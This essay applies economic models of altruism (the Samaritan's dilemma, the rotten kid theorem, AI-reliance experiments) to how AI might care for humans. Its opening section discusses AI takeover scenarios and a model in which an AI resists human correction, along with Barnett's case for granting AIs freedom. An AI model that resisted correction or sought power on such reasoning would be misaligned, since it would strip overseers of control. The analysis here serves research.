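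Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that people could be fairly safe even from AIs that don't care about them. As people lose influence, AIs can harm them more easily but gain less by doing so. Few people today have reason to fight hunter-gatherers, though more might if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments. Barnett considers the objection that people often destroy wild animals' habitats without wishing the animals harm. He answers that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and that AIs may protect less capable agents because each AI expects to be less capable itself once better AIs arrive.

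Mohseni agrees that people keep their resources if the AI can get everything it wants without taking them. But an AI with an insatiable goal wants those resources too, and it can take them without violence by outbidding people. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about chimpanzees, which are endangered mostly because humans want land and wood. Humans already have plenty of land, but they can keep it and take the chimpanzees' land too.

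Mohseni also offers a reply that doesn't depend on insatiable goals. People may value being able to correct the AI, and an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist correction. If people put a weight c on this control, use it with probability ρ, and the AI's goal is worth g to it (at most 1), then an AI with all the bargaining power must have

α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c)

With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the required level of care is 0.17 if people correct the AI 10% of the time and 0.64 if they correct it 90% of the time. Better oversight requires a more caring AI because the AI has more to lose by accepting it. The required level doesn't rise with κ, however. It also assumes that no material gain could compensate people for losing all control. Barnett would be content with a comfortable retirement, so much of this disagreement is about what people should accept.

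### Would slight concern be enough?

In 2023, Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, debated AIs that care only a little about humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that a completely indifferent AI would destroy humanity because it could use the energy in living things and in sunlight, and because people might build a rival AI. He added that making an AI care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

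Christiano replied that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. Because these sacrifices are so small, even a tiny preference for or against people's survival would outweigh the benefit of using their resources. Humanity would spend much more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on many goals, such as preserving the environment. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thought conflict was a more likely cause than indifference.

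In a later exchange, Christiano defined kindness as respecting the preferences of weak agents that already exist. He estimated that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to this. Since humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, he saw no reason to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well. Christiano thought that selection would barely act against such a small preference. Mohseni's model supports this, because a variant that gives away a trillionth of its resources grows only a trillionth more slowly, and a very small sanction would offset the difference.

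Soares accepted that a trillionth of an AI's resources could give people a good future if used in the right way, but he thought that most ways of caring about preferences would end badly. An AI might grant every wish, leaving only the most careful people alive. It would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. It could also lead people, through changes they accepted one at a time, to a life they would have rejected at the start. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship before fulfilling its wishes.

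Christiano answered that most people would ask the aliens, and would try something else if the aliens hated the proposed help. Respecting others' preferences normally includes respecting their independence, and we can see that they don't want to die without a complete theory of what they would want on reflection. This made Soares a little more willing to believe that an AI might keep people alive and reshape them instead of killing them.

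Grossmann's experiment gives some support to both sides. Most carers left the other person's decision alone, but those who intervened seem to have partly followed their own tastes. The experiment was about €15 payments, so it is weak evidence about how humans would treat aliens and even weaker evidence about how an AI would treat humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case against slight concern in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book. They argue that having some human-like values is different from having all human values at a low weight. An AI's preferences would also affect one another. Someone who wants to preserve nature might still remove parasites that cause terrible suffering, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit people. It might also hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals equally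 and build a paradise for tiny worms called nematodes.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They also concede that nobody would need to list and weight every human value, because an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to do. That aim is very close to non-paternalistic altruism, but they don't expect current training methods to produce it reliably.

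### Niceness and boundaries

In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to describe the right kind of care. Clippy is a hypothetical AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. In Carlsmith's view, nice people differ from Clippy because they respond directly to what others want. Someone who woke up among aliens and could escape by killing them all would have a reason not to, simply because the aliens don't want to die. Wanting to make something better than paperclips wouldn't provide this reason. A utilitarian who wanted to fill the universe with the most efficient form of pleasure would still have a use for everyone's atoms, as Clippy does.

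Carlsmith doesn't think niceness means adopting everyone's preferences as one's own, which would give weight to the wishes of sadists. He thinks it also involves respecting boundaries. He imagines law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but they don't seize the paperclip makers' houses to put them to better use.

Respecting boundaries partly answers Soares's objection. An AI that left people in charge of their own territory wouldn't have to work out a complete ranking of outcomes for their lives, so it would have fewer chances to get the ranking wrong. But somebody still has to decide where the boundaries lie. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is difficult, and that some things, such as child abuse, justify crossing them.

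He also distinguishes AIs that kill people and take their property from AIs that respect everyone's rights but gradually come to own most of the universe and fill it with paperclips. He would consider the second outcome a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from the first. Slight concern for existing people might prevent the killing but would do little about the waste. Christiano and Soares both want more than survival, so slight concern would secure only part of what either wants, even if Christiano is right about it.

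### Slight concern in the model

Suppose, following Christiano's estimate, that people need a billionth of the resources, so s is a billion in Mohseni's formulas. At κ = 1,000, an AI with all the bargaining power needs an α of only about three in a million. If κ is also a billion, it needs 0.73, and if κ is 100 billion, it needs 0.996. An AI that values the logarithm of its goal output needs about three in a billion at any κ. Christiano could therefore be right that people need only a tiny share of the resources but wrong that slight concern is enough, if the AI's use for resources has grown even faster than people's needs have shrunk. The model shows what this part of the dispute depends on, but it contains no evidence about which kind of goal training produces.

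The model can't represent Soares's objection, because the human payoff depends only on the share of resources that people get. An AI that grants reckless wishes may leave people the same share as one that lets them run their own affairs, in which case the formula gives both outcomes the same value. To distinguish them, the model would need a u that also depends on what the AI does with that share.

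Some mistakes would then only increase the share of resources that a carer has to give people. The carer who spends 60% of every gift on vegetables would have to give them about 14% of the resources instead of 10% to bring them back to their baseline. But no share is large enough if an AI replaces people with edited versions that it prefers.

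## Does reliable help lead people to do less for themselves?

The altruist who divides 100 units takes the other person's situation as given. But people who expect help may change their situation beforehand by doing less for themselves, for example by saving less or not learning to do a job that the helper will do for them. This can leave the helper with a worse outcome than it could have had, a problem economists call the Samaritan's dilemma.

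### Buchanan's game

The name comes from James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which *The Independent Review* republished in 2025. A helper chooses whether to give, and another person chooses how much to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* ranks the four outcomes for each player from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) as follows, with the helper's payoff first.

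| | Person works more | Person works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper doesn't give | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper prefers to give whether or not the person works. The person knows this, so they work less and get a payoff of 4 instead of 3, while the helper gets 3 instead of 4. Sescon shows that it makes no difference who moves first. A helper that refused to give at the outset would get the person to work, but its own payoff would be only 2.

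The helper could do better by giving only if the person works. The person would then get 3 by working and 1 by not working, and so would work. But if the person tested the threat by working less, the helper would have to refuse, getting 1 instead of the 3 that giving would bring. Buchanan thought that modern people had become too soft to refuse.

Buchanan called this the active version of the dilemma. Once the helper has given, it wants the person to work more, though the person would rather work less. A pure non-paternalist wouldn't have this preference. According to an essay in ProMarket, Buchanan assumed that the helper gives to influence the person's behaviour and gets no satisfaction from the person being better off. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* argues that altruism alone can't explain the dilemma, and adds to the explanation a dislike of helping people who don't reciprocate.

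*Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) models a passive helper that cares only about the cost of its gift and the person's own utility. Suppose the person's utility is 8 with help and little work, 7 with help and more work, 6 with no help and more work, and 0 with no help and little work. The helper's payoff is the person's utility, minus the gift's cost of 3 if it helps.

| | Person works more | Person works less |
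|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 4, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Helper doesn't give | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

This game has two outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. In one, the person works and gets no help, and in the other, they work less and get help. If the person moves first, they work less and the helper rescues them, but if the helper moves first, it refuses to help and the person works. Dijkstra proves that a passive helper can always get its preferred outcome, or first best, by moving first, but never by moving last. This is because the person's effort affects nobody else directly, which isn't true of every situation where an altruist helps.

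Non-paternalistic altruism can therefore produce the dilemma, but only when the person can act before the helper has settled how much to give.

### A savings example

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, analysed how one person can take a free ride on another's concern. We can see how this works with a person who has 10 units now and can save some of them for later. An altruist will have 10 units later and can give some of them to the person. The person's utility is

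u = ln(consumption now) + ln(consumption later)

and the altruist maximises ln(its own consumption) + u, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

If the altruist decides last, it looks at what the person has saved and splits everything available later equally between the two of them. Someone who saves s units therefore has (10 + s)/2 later. Saving one more unit costs a full unit of consumption now but adds only half a unit later, because the gift shrinks by the other half. Lagerlöf (2002), in *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma*, describes this as an implicit tax on saving. The person maximises

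ln(10 − s) + ln((10 + s)/2)

which is highest when s is zero. They save nothing and consume 10 now and 5 later, and the altruist consumes 5.

Now suppose the altruist can commit to a gift of g before the person decides. Saving no longer reduces the gift, so the person spreads their 10 + g units evenly over the two periods. The altruist chooses g to maximise

ln(10 − g) + 2 ln((10 + g)/2)

which gives g = 3.33. The person consumes 6.67 now and 6.67 later, and the altruist consumes 6.67. This is the altruist's first best, since it would divide the 20 units in the same way if it controlled the person's saving too.

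Without commitment, the person consumes 10 units in the first period and 5 in the second, but would rather have 7.5 in each, which would require nothing more from the altruist. The person would be just as happy with 7.07 in each period, or 14.14 in total, so the poor timing wastes 0.86 of the 15 units.

Yet the person prefers even the wasteful outcome to the altruist's first best, which gives them only 13.33 units. To make both better off, the altruist has to promise a larger gift. If it commits to 5 units, the person saves 2.5 units, which lets them consume 7.5 in each period. In this example, any promise between about 4.1 and 6.2 units is better for both than no promise.

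Lagerlöf finds that people save too little only if the altruist's care is neither too weak nor too strong. The table shows what happens in our example when the altruist decides last.

| α | Person saves | Person consumes now | Person consumes later | Altruist consumes | Units wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.9 |
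| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.03 |

When α is below 0.25, the person can expect so little help that they save for themselves and receive nothing. Just above 0.25, they stop saving altogether. The altruist with an α of 0.3 gives 3 units, but the person ends up only as well off as if they had managed alone with an extra 0.95 units. This waste falls as α rises further, because the gift gets closer to the amount the person would want to set aside. An AI with an α near 1 would cause very little waste, but it would have almost nothing left for its own goal.

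### Commitment and its costs

A promise to give only 3.33 units is hard to keep. If the person saves nothing anyway, they will later have only 3.33 and the altruist will have 6.67. The altruist would then want to give another 1.67.

- If it gives in, the person consumes 10 and then 5, which they value as much as 7.07 in each period.
- If it refuses, the person consumes 10 and then 3.33, which they value as much as 5.77 in each period.

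If the person had saved as intended, they would have had 6.67 in each period. Testing the altruist therefore leaves them better off if it gives in and worse off if it doesn't, so the promise works only if the person believes it. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to refuse. A firm rule also harms people it isn't aimed at, such as someone who saved and then lost the money to a thief.

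Letting somebody else decide is one way to make refusal easier. Of the three remedies Schmidtchen examines in *To Help or not to Help*, including punishing the person in repeated games, only delegating the decision works. *On the Samaritan's Dilemma, Foreign Aid, and Freedom* (2018) cites a finding that donors who can't observe a country's reforms may do better by delegating to someone less altruistic. In our savings example, though, less altruism doesn't help by itself. A delegate with an α of 0.3 would give less, and the person still wouldn't save. A delegate with an α of 0.2 would give nothing, an outcome the original altruist values exactly as much as the wasteful one. The delegate needs to be better than the original altruist at keeping promises.

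Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory social security as another remedy. If a law makes the person save 3.33 units, the altruist chooses to give 3.33, and everyone consumes 6.67. Nobody has to refuse help to a person in need. But the law overrides the person's choice and leaves them worse off, by their own ranking, than if they were free to rely on the altruist.

The dilemma is also milder when the helper doesn't know how much help the person needs. People who expect to be poor later have the most reason to save, so a helper may treat saving as a sign of need. Lagerlöf shows that needy people then save more than they would if the helper knew their circumstances, and sometimes save the efficient amount. An AI that knew its users' finances in detail would remove this reason to save.

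### Why a non-paternalist might restrict a gift

Bruce and Waldman disagreed with Pollak's view that only paternalists give tied gifts. According to Lagerlöf, their argument, like Stephen Coate's, concerns a government that helps someone on two occasions. If the first transfer is cash, people spend too much of it, because being poorer later brings them a bigger second transfer. Making the first transfer an investment they can't sell keeps them from spending it early.

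The savings example shows this if we treat the person's 10 units as the first transfer. Given 10 in cash, the person spends all of it now and gets 5 later. If the government instead gives 6.67 in cash and locks 3.33 in an investment that pays out later, the person consumes 6.67 now. The government then adds 3.33 to the investment and everyone consumes 6.67, so it reaches its first best without threatening or refusing anyone.

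The person would have preferred the cash here too. The government can make both sides better off than in the wasteful outcome by giving 7.5 in cash, locking away 7.5 and keeping 5. It then won't want to give more later, because the person will already have more than the government does.

The government isn't replacing the person's ranking with its own when it restricts a gift this way, though the restriction looks paternalistic. We can distinguish this from paternalism by asking whether the government would still restrict the gift if it couldn't give anything later. A non-paternalist would then give cash, because the person would save 5 units without being told to, whereas a carer that thought saving was virtuous would still restrict the gift.

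Help can also make effort more worthwhile. Sescon describes a farming family that works four hours a day and is short of food. If an aid agency gives them more food than they lack, they might cut their work to two hours. But a small tractor and some training could lead them to work eight hours if they have spare land. A family without spare land might work less after getting the same tractor, because they could rent it out and live partly on the income. Sescon argues that the Samaritan's dilemma arises only when help substitutes for effort. In data on Philippine households, gifts and money from relatives substituted for work overall, but were associated with more work among people who worked long hours.

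### When help is cheap

An AI may be able to help with very little effort. Suppose that learning a task takes a person 4 units of effort and means they won't need help with it later. If a human helper would need 10 units to do the task for them, it would be better overall for the person to learn, but someone who can count on the helper has no reason to. If an AI needs only 0.1 units, it is better overall for the person not to learn. Similarly, people with washing machines lose little by never learning to wash clothes by hand.

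Doing less is a loss if the person values something the effort would have given them. They may want to have a skill for its own sake, or need it to check the AI's work or to manage without the AI. A well-informed person could weigh this loss for themselves, but some kinds of help make it harder to act on their conclusion.

One is help that fades as people improve. Suppose an AI editor brings every essay up to a mark of 80. A student who would have scored 50 alone gains 30 marks, and one who would have scored 60 gains 20. Practice that takes the first student from 50 to 60 doesn't change the final mark, so it faces an implicit tax of 100%. The practice would still help in an exam without the editor, but the student may give too little weight to an exam so far away, as Nadia did with the harm from smoking, or may not notice what they are failing to learn.

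### Relying on AI to save effort

Researchers often say that people "over-rely" on AI when they accept its advice although their own judgement would have been better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that people can do this without making any mistake. In their model, someone sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or works out an answer alone. They earn a reward if the final answer is right and pay a penalty if it's wrong, and working alone also costs effort. They accept the AI's answer when

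AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − effort cost/(reward + penalty)

With a reward and a penalty of 10 each and an effort cost of 2, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 85% of the time working alone accepts the answer of an AI that is right 78% of the time, because accepting is worth 5.6 on average and working alone is worth 7 − 2 = 5.

Whether this is *over*-reliance depends on whose valuations count. By the person's own utility, which includes the effort, accepting the help is the better choice, so a non-paternalistic assistant has no reason to discourage it. The loss falls on others who need the right answer, such as an employer or a patient. The model also leaves out any skill the person would have gained by working alone.

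Holstein and colleagues propose paying people a bonus for correct answers they work out themselves. If the bonus equals the effort cost divided by the person's accuracy (about 2.35 in our example), the person accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are.

They tested this idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third group, under a targeted scheme, earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

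| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. Some of this drop was superficial, since participants admitted choosing to solve images just for the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images that people classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. But it also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer on images the AI classifies better.

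Overall accuracy changed by about one percentage point in either direction. Holstein and colleagues report these changes as statistically significant, using a test that gives more weight to participants with more precise results. Differences this small would not normally be distinguishable from chance with 60 people in each group. The experiment is good evidence that people's reliance on AI responds to payment. It didn't vary how much effort the images took, so it is weaker evidence that effort explains why people relied on AI in the first place.

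### Working alone after using an AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States to test what happens when help stops. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

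The second experiment repeated this with minor changes to the procedure. The third used practice reading questions for an American college entrance exam, with five questions before the researchers removed the assistant and three after. The table compares the two groups' results on the final three problems. The effect size is the difference in correct answers, measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: AI group / control | Effect size | Skipped: AI group / control |
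|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. This excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a test taken before the AI was available. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and then took it away, in case losing part of the screen was distracting. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points but remained statistically significant.

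The evidence that people gave up more easily is less consistent. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments, but not in the second, which was the largest.

How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or explanations, and 12% hadn't used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers got 65% right and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints got 76% right and skipped 5%, much like the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. Those who never used it did best, getting 89% right, which suggests that the groups did differ in some way.

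Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons help might make people less persistent. Quick answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel harder. People who don't struggle with problems also don't find out what they can do.

A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the control group had practised on 11 or 12 problems while many people in the AI group had not. In that case the AI group failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and people were tested immediately afterwards, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it builds up. Liu and colleagues cite other researchers' longer-term evidence. High school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed to guide them did less harm. Undergraduates who used AI for coursework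 also remembered less of the material later.

### Strategic reliance and lost skill

The Samaritan's dilemma is about strategic reliance, in which people do less because they expect help. Such reliance can stop as soon as the terms change, and Holstein and colleagues' participants did accept the AI's answers less often once a bonus gave them a reason to. In Liu and colleagues' final problems, the assistant was gone and participants couldn't bring it back by doing badly, so their lower scores reflected something other than strategic reliance.

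Strategic reliance and loss of skill need different remedies. If people make less effort because they expect help, a helper can get them to try by credibly committing to refuse. But refusing someone who no longer has the skill just leaves them without help. They need practice, and perhaps more help while they get it.

Strategic reliance can make people less skilled, which makes them rely on AI more. In the model of accepting or solving, someone who is right 85% of the time accepts answers from an AI that is right at least 75% of the time. If lack of practice lowers their own accuracy to 75%, that threshold falls to 65%. If working alone also comes to feel like twice as much effort, it falls to 55%. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but someone who foresaw the whole sequence might choose to keep practising.

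When an AI gives hints instead of answers, the help is similar to a tied gift. A hint makes the person's own effort more productive and is harder to use as a substitute for that effort. Liu and colleagues doubt that changes of this kind would help more than marginally, and their results on hints are promising but don't show that the approach works. If one chatbot won't give a student the answer, the student can also ask another.

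In the economic model, a non-paternalistic government ties its gifts because people who spend everything now will need costly help later. That gives an AI little reason to withhold answers if it can keep helping at almost no cost. The remaining reason is the value that people themselves place on being able to do things alone. Liu and colleagues didn't ask their participants whether they cared about fractions. For an adult earning $2.60 in an online study, letting the AI do the fractions may have been the right choice. But a child who wants to learn algebra needs fractions first, so an assistant that cared about what the child wanted would have a good reason to offer a hint instead of the answer. If it also insisted on hints for an accountant who only wanted to finish a spreadsheet, it would be following its own view of how the accountant should live.

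## When do selfish people serve the common interest under an altruist's care?

In the savings example, a person takes advantage of an altruist who decides last how much to give, but deciding last can also lead selfish people to serve the common interest. Becker argued that if the caring head of a family gives money to every other member, even selfish members will act to maximize the family's total income. He called this the rotten kid theorem.

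### Giving up 3 to gain 1

Suppose a parent has 30 units of money and a selfish child has 10. The parent wants both to have the same amount, so the parent gives the child 10 and each ends up with 20. Now suppose the child can give up 3 units to bring the parent 5, for example by skipping a paid shift to help in the parent's shop. The parent then has 35 and the child has 7, so the parent gives the child 14 and each ends up with 21. The child cares only about their own money but helps anyway, because the total rises from 40 to 42 and the child gets half of it.

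For the same reason, the child won't do something that gains them 5 units and costs the parent 8. That would leave 37 units in total, or 18.5 each.

The parent only has to look at what each family member has and share it, without promising a reward, threatening a punishment or even knowing what the child did. Becker showed that the same thing happens when the act benefits a sibling, because the parent gives less to the sibling and more to the child who made the sacrifice. Even envious children behave this way. In Becker's view, one loving member is enough to lead the others, by "an invisible hand", to act as if they loved everyone too.

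### The proof with one good

In *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) proves the theorem for a family in which each child cares only about how much money they end up with. Let a be the list of everyone's actions and m(a) the family's total income.

1. Everyone acts, which determines m(a).
2. The head decides how much each person should end up with. These amounts must add up to m(a), so the head's favourite division depends only on the total. Call person i's part xᵢ(m).
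3. The head gives each person the difference between xᵢ(m) and what they already have.
4. If xᵢ(m) rises with m, each person ends up with the most money by making m(a) as large as possible.

In the example above, xᵢ(m) is m/2.

Step 3 works only if the head gives something to everyone, because the head can't take money away. Suppose the child starts with 25 units and the parent with 15. Helping would leave the child with 22 and the parent with 20. The parent would still give nothing, so the child would lose 3.

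An altruist that cares too little has the same problem. With logarithmic utilities, a parent with an α of 0.2 wants the child to have only a fifth of the total, so a child who has 10 of the 40 units gets no gift. If the child helped, the parent would bring them up to only 8.4 units, less than the 10 they already have, so the child doesn't help.

Step 4 requires each person's part to grow when the total grows. Economists then call that part a normal good for the head. If a parent always tops a child up to exactly 20 units, a selfish child has no reason to help raise the total, because the child will have 20 either way.

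Becker also notes that his conclusions hold fully only if the head is content to give general purchasing power, as a non-paternalist would be. If the parent gave the extra 4 units as vegetables the child didn't want, the child might value them less than the 3 units of money they gave up.

### Lazy rotten kids

Bergstrom's *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) uses examples to show that the theorem can fail when people value things besides money. Some of his rotten kids are "lazy": they also care about leisure.

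We can see the problem with a child who has 10 hours to divide between leisure and work that pays 6 units an hour. The parent has 48 units. The child's utility is

u = x × L

where x is the money the child ends up with and L is their hours of leisure. The parent puts equal weight on the logarithm of its own money and the logarithm of u, which leads it to divide the family's money equally however much the child works.

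| Child works | Family's money | Each ends up with | Child's leisure | Child's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 54 | 27 | 9 hours | 243 |
| 4 hours | 72 | 36 | 6 hours | 216 |

The parent would most like the child to work 4 hours, but the child chooses to work 1. For each hour of work, the child gives up an hour of leisure but gains only 3 of the 6 units they earn, because the parent reduces the gift by the other 3.

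This outcome is inefficient as well as disappointing for the parent. If the child worked 4 hours and received 44 of the 72 units, the child's utility would be 264 and the parent would have 28 units, so both would be better off than when the child works 1 hour. But a parent who decides last would divide the 72 units equally. Dijkstra found that whenever an altruist who moves last misses its first best, the outcome is also inefficient.

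The conflict shrinks as the parent cares more. The child chooses to work 1 hour whatever α is, as long as the parent gives something. A parent with an α of 0.9 would want the child to work about 1.5 hours, and one with an α of 1 would want the 1 hour the child chooses.

Problems can also arise without leisure. *A Survey of Theories of the Family* (Bergstrom, 1995) discusses Becker's example of a husband who controls the family's money and loves his wife. He likes to read in bed, but the light keeps her awake. While he is out, an electrician offers to disable the light in a way that he will never trace to her. Becker argued that even a selfish wife would refuse, because her husband would be worse off and would give her less, but Bergstrom showed that she might accept.

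Suppose the couple has 40 units of money. With the light, the husband's utility is 1.5 times his money and the wife's equals hers. Without it, his utility equals his money and hers is 1.2 times her money. If he weighs their utilities as the parent did, he divides the money equally in both cases. His utility is then 30 with the light and 20 without it, and hers is 20 with the light and 24 without it. He prefers to keep the light, but she is better off accepting the electrician's offer.

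### Changing the price of one's own utility

In both examples, someone's act changes how much the altruist must give up to raise that person's utility. Another unit of money adds 6 to the child's utility when the child has 6 hours of leisure, and 9 when they have 9 hours. With the extra rest, the parent needs a third less money to raise the child's utility by the same amount, so the parent gives the child more utility even though the family has less money. Disabling the light has a similar effect. For each unit of utility the husband gives up, he can add about 0.67 to his wife's with the light and 1.2 without it.

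Selfish people serve the common interest if they can't do this. For an altruist that hands out money, Bergstrom showed that everyone's utility must have the form

uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

Here xᵢ is person i's money and a is again the list of everyone's actions. Actions can affect people directly through Bᵢ, which may differ from person to person. They can also change the value of a unit of money through A, which must be the same for everyone. Moving money from one person to another therefore doesn't change the sum of their utilities. That sum is A(a)m(a) plus all the Bᵢ(a), so it depends only on people's actions. The altruist divides up this sum, and everyone wants it to be as large as possible.

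The lazy child fails this condition because A is L for the child and 1 for the parent. Leisure would cause no problem if the child valued every hour of it at, say, 4 units of money. Another hour of work would then add 6 − 4 = 2 to the sum, and the child would get 1 of those 2. The child would keep adding hours of work as long as the parent was still giving something.

Bergstrom's form makes every extra unit of money equally valuable to a person, which rules out the logarithmic utilities that economists often use. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (Gugl and Leroux, 2015) relaxes this requirement, allowing each person's utility to be, for example, the logarithm of Bergstrom's form. The altruist must then treat people's utilities as substitutes, so that when one person's utility takes more money to raise, the altruist provides more utility to others. An altruist that maximises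 a weighted sum, such as (1 − α)G + αu, does this. But A still has to be the same for everyone, so the result doesn't apply to the parent of the lazy child.

Bergstrom concluded that the theorem fails once a model includes even "slight concessions toward realism". Most people value leisure, sleep and other things in ways that affect what money is worth to them. The theorem is most convincing for choices that mainly move money or time around, such as skipping a shift to help in the shop.

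### Moving first and moving last

Becker didn't discuss whether the parent or the child acts first. According to Dijkstra, Hirshleifer (1977) was the first to point out that the parent must act last, in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism*. Hirshleifer cited King Lear, who gives his kingdom to his daughters before finding out how they will treat him. In the first example, a parent who hands over 10 units in advance leaves the child with 20, and the child would then lose 3 by helping.

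The Samaritan's dilemma suggests that the altruist should move first instead, because people then can't manipulate it by making themselves needier. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) reconciles this result with the rotten kid theorem by finding the conditions under which each order lets an altruist reach its first best, regardless of exactly how it balances its concerns.

- **Moving first** works if and only if, at the margin, each person's act affects that person alone. Effects on others do no harm if they cancel out when the altruist adds them up.
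- **Moving last** works if and only if no one can manipulate the price of their own payoff, which is what it costs the altruist to raise that person's utility by one unit.

The first condition means that a selfish person already takes into account everything about their choice that the altruist cares about. The second means that a selfish person can get more from the altruist only by increasing the total. The table applies both conditions to our examples.

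| The child's choice | Parent's first best | Parent moves first | Parent moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to spend 3 to bring the parent 5 | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Working hours, when the child gets the wages | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Working hours, when the parent gets the wages | 4 hours | 0 hours | 1 hour |

In the second row, the parent moves first and gives the child 12 units. The child then works 4 hours and earns 24, so each has 36 units.

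Neither order of moves gives the parent its first best in the third row. The child's work benefits the parent, so a child who has already received a fixed gift has no reason to work. If the parent waits, the child can still rest so that each unit the parent gives raises the child's utility by more. But the parent can reach its first best by promising the child 6 units for each hour of work as well as the gift of 12, which makes the third row equivalent to the second. Dijkstra mentions this kind of payment, in which an altruist who moves first rewards behaviour that benefits others.

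In some cases, either order works. If the child values only money and can earn an extra 5 units at no cost to anyone, they will do so whether the parent gives before or after they act.

Changing when it gives doesn't help an altruist that needs the same person both to save and to serve the common interest. As Bergstrom explains in his survey, parents who give late discourage their children from saving, but if they give only early, the children have no reason to serve the family's interest later.

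Dijkstra's results apply to people who interact once and know one another's payoffs. He acknowledges that altruism is more common in ongoing relationships, where an altruist moves both before and after everyone else.

### An AI that divides its help among users

Becker extended his theorem from families to a charitable person and all the people who receive that person's charity. An AI that divides a limited amount of help among its users is in a similar position. Becker and Dijkstra weren't writing about AI, so the application of their theorems that follows isn't theirs.

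Suppose an AI can do 30 hours of work this week for two colleagues, Priya and Tom, and wants to leave them with equal amounts to do. Priya has 20 hours of work and Tom has 40, so the AI does 5 hours of Priya's work and 25 of Tom's, which leaves each of them with 15. Priya could also spend 3 hours tidying a shared dataset, which would save Tom 5 hours.

If the AI decides how to help after Priya has tidied the dataset, she has 23 hours of work and Tom has 35. The AI does 9 hours of hers and 21 of his, leaving each with 14, so helping Tom saves Priya an hour. If the AI had decided on Monday morning to give her 5 hours of help and him 25, regardless of what she did, tidying the dataset would have left her with 18 hours of work instead of 15.

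The two orders require different things of the AI and its users.

| | AI decides first | AI decides last |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must know | What each user will need and how they will respond to a fixed amount of help | What each user needs now and how much an hour of help is worth to them |
| What the AI must do | Keep to its decision | Give some help to every user whose behaviour matters |
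| What users must know | How much help they will get | How their acts affect others and how the AI will respond |
| When it works | Users' choices affect only themselves | Users can't change how cheaply the AI can raise their utility |

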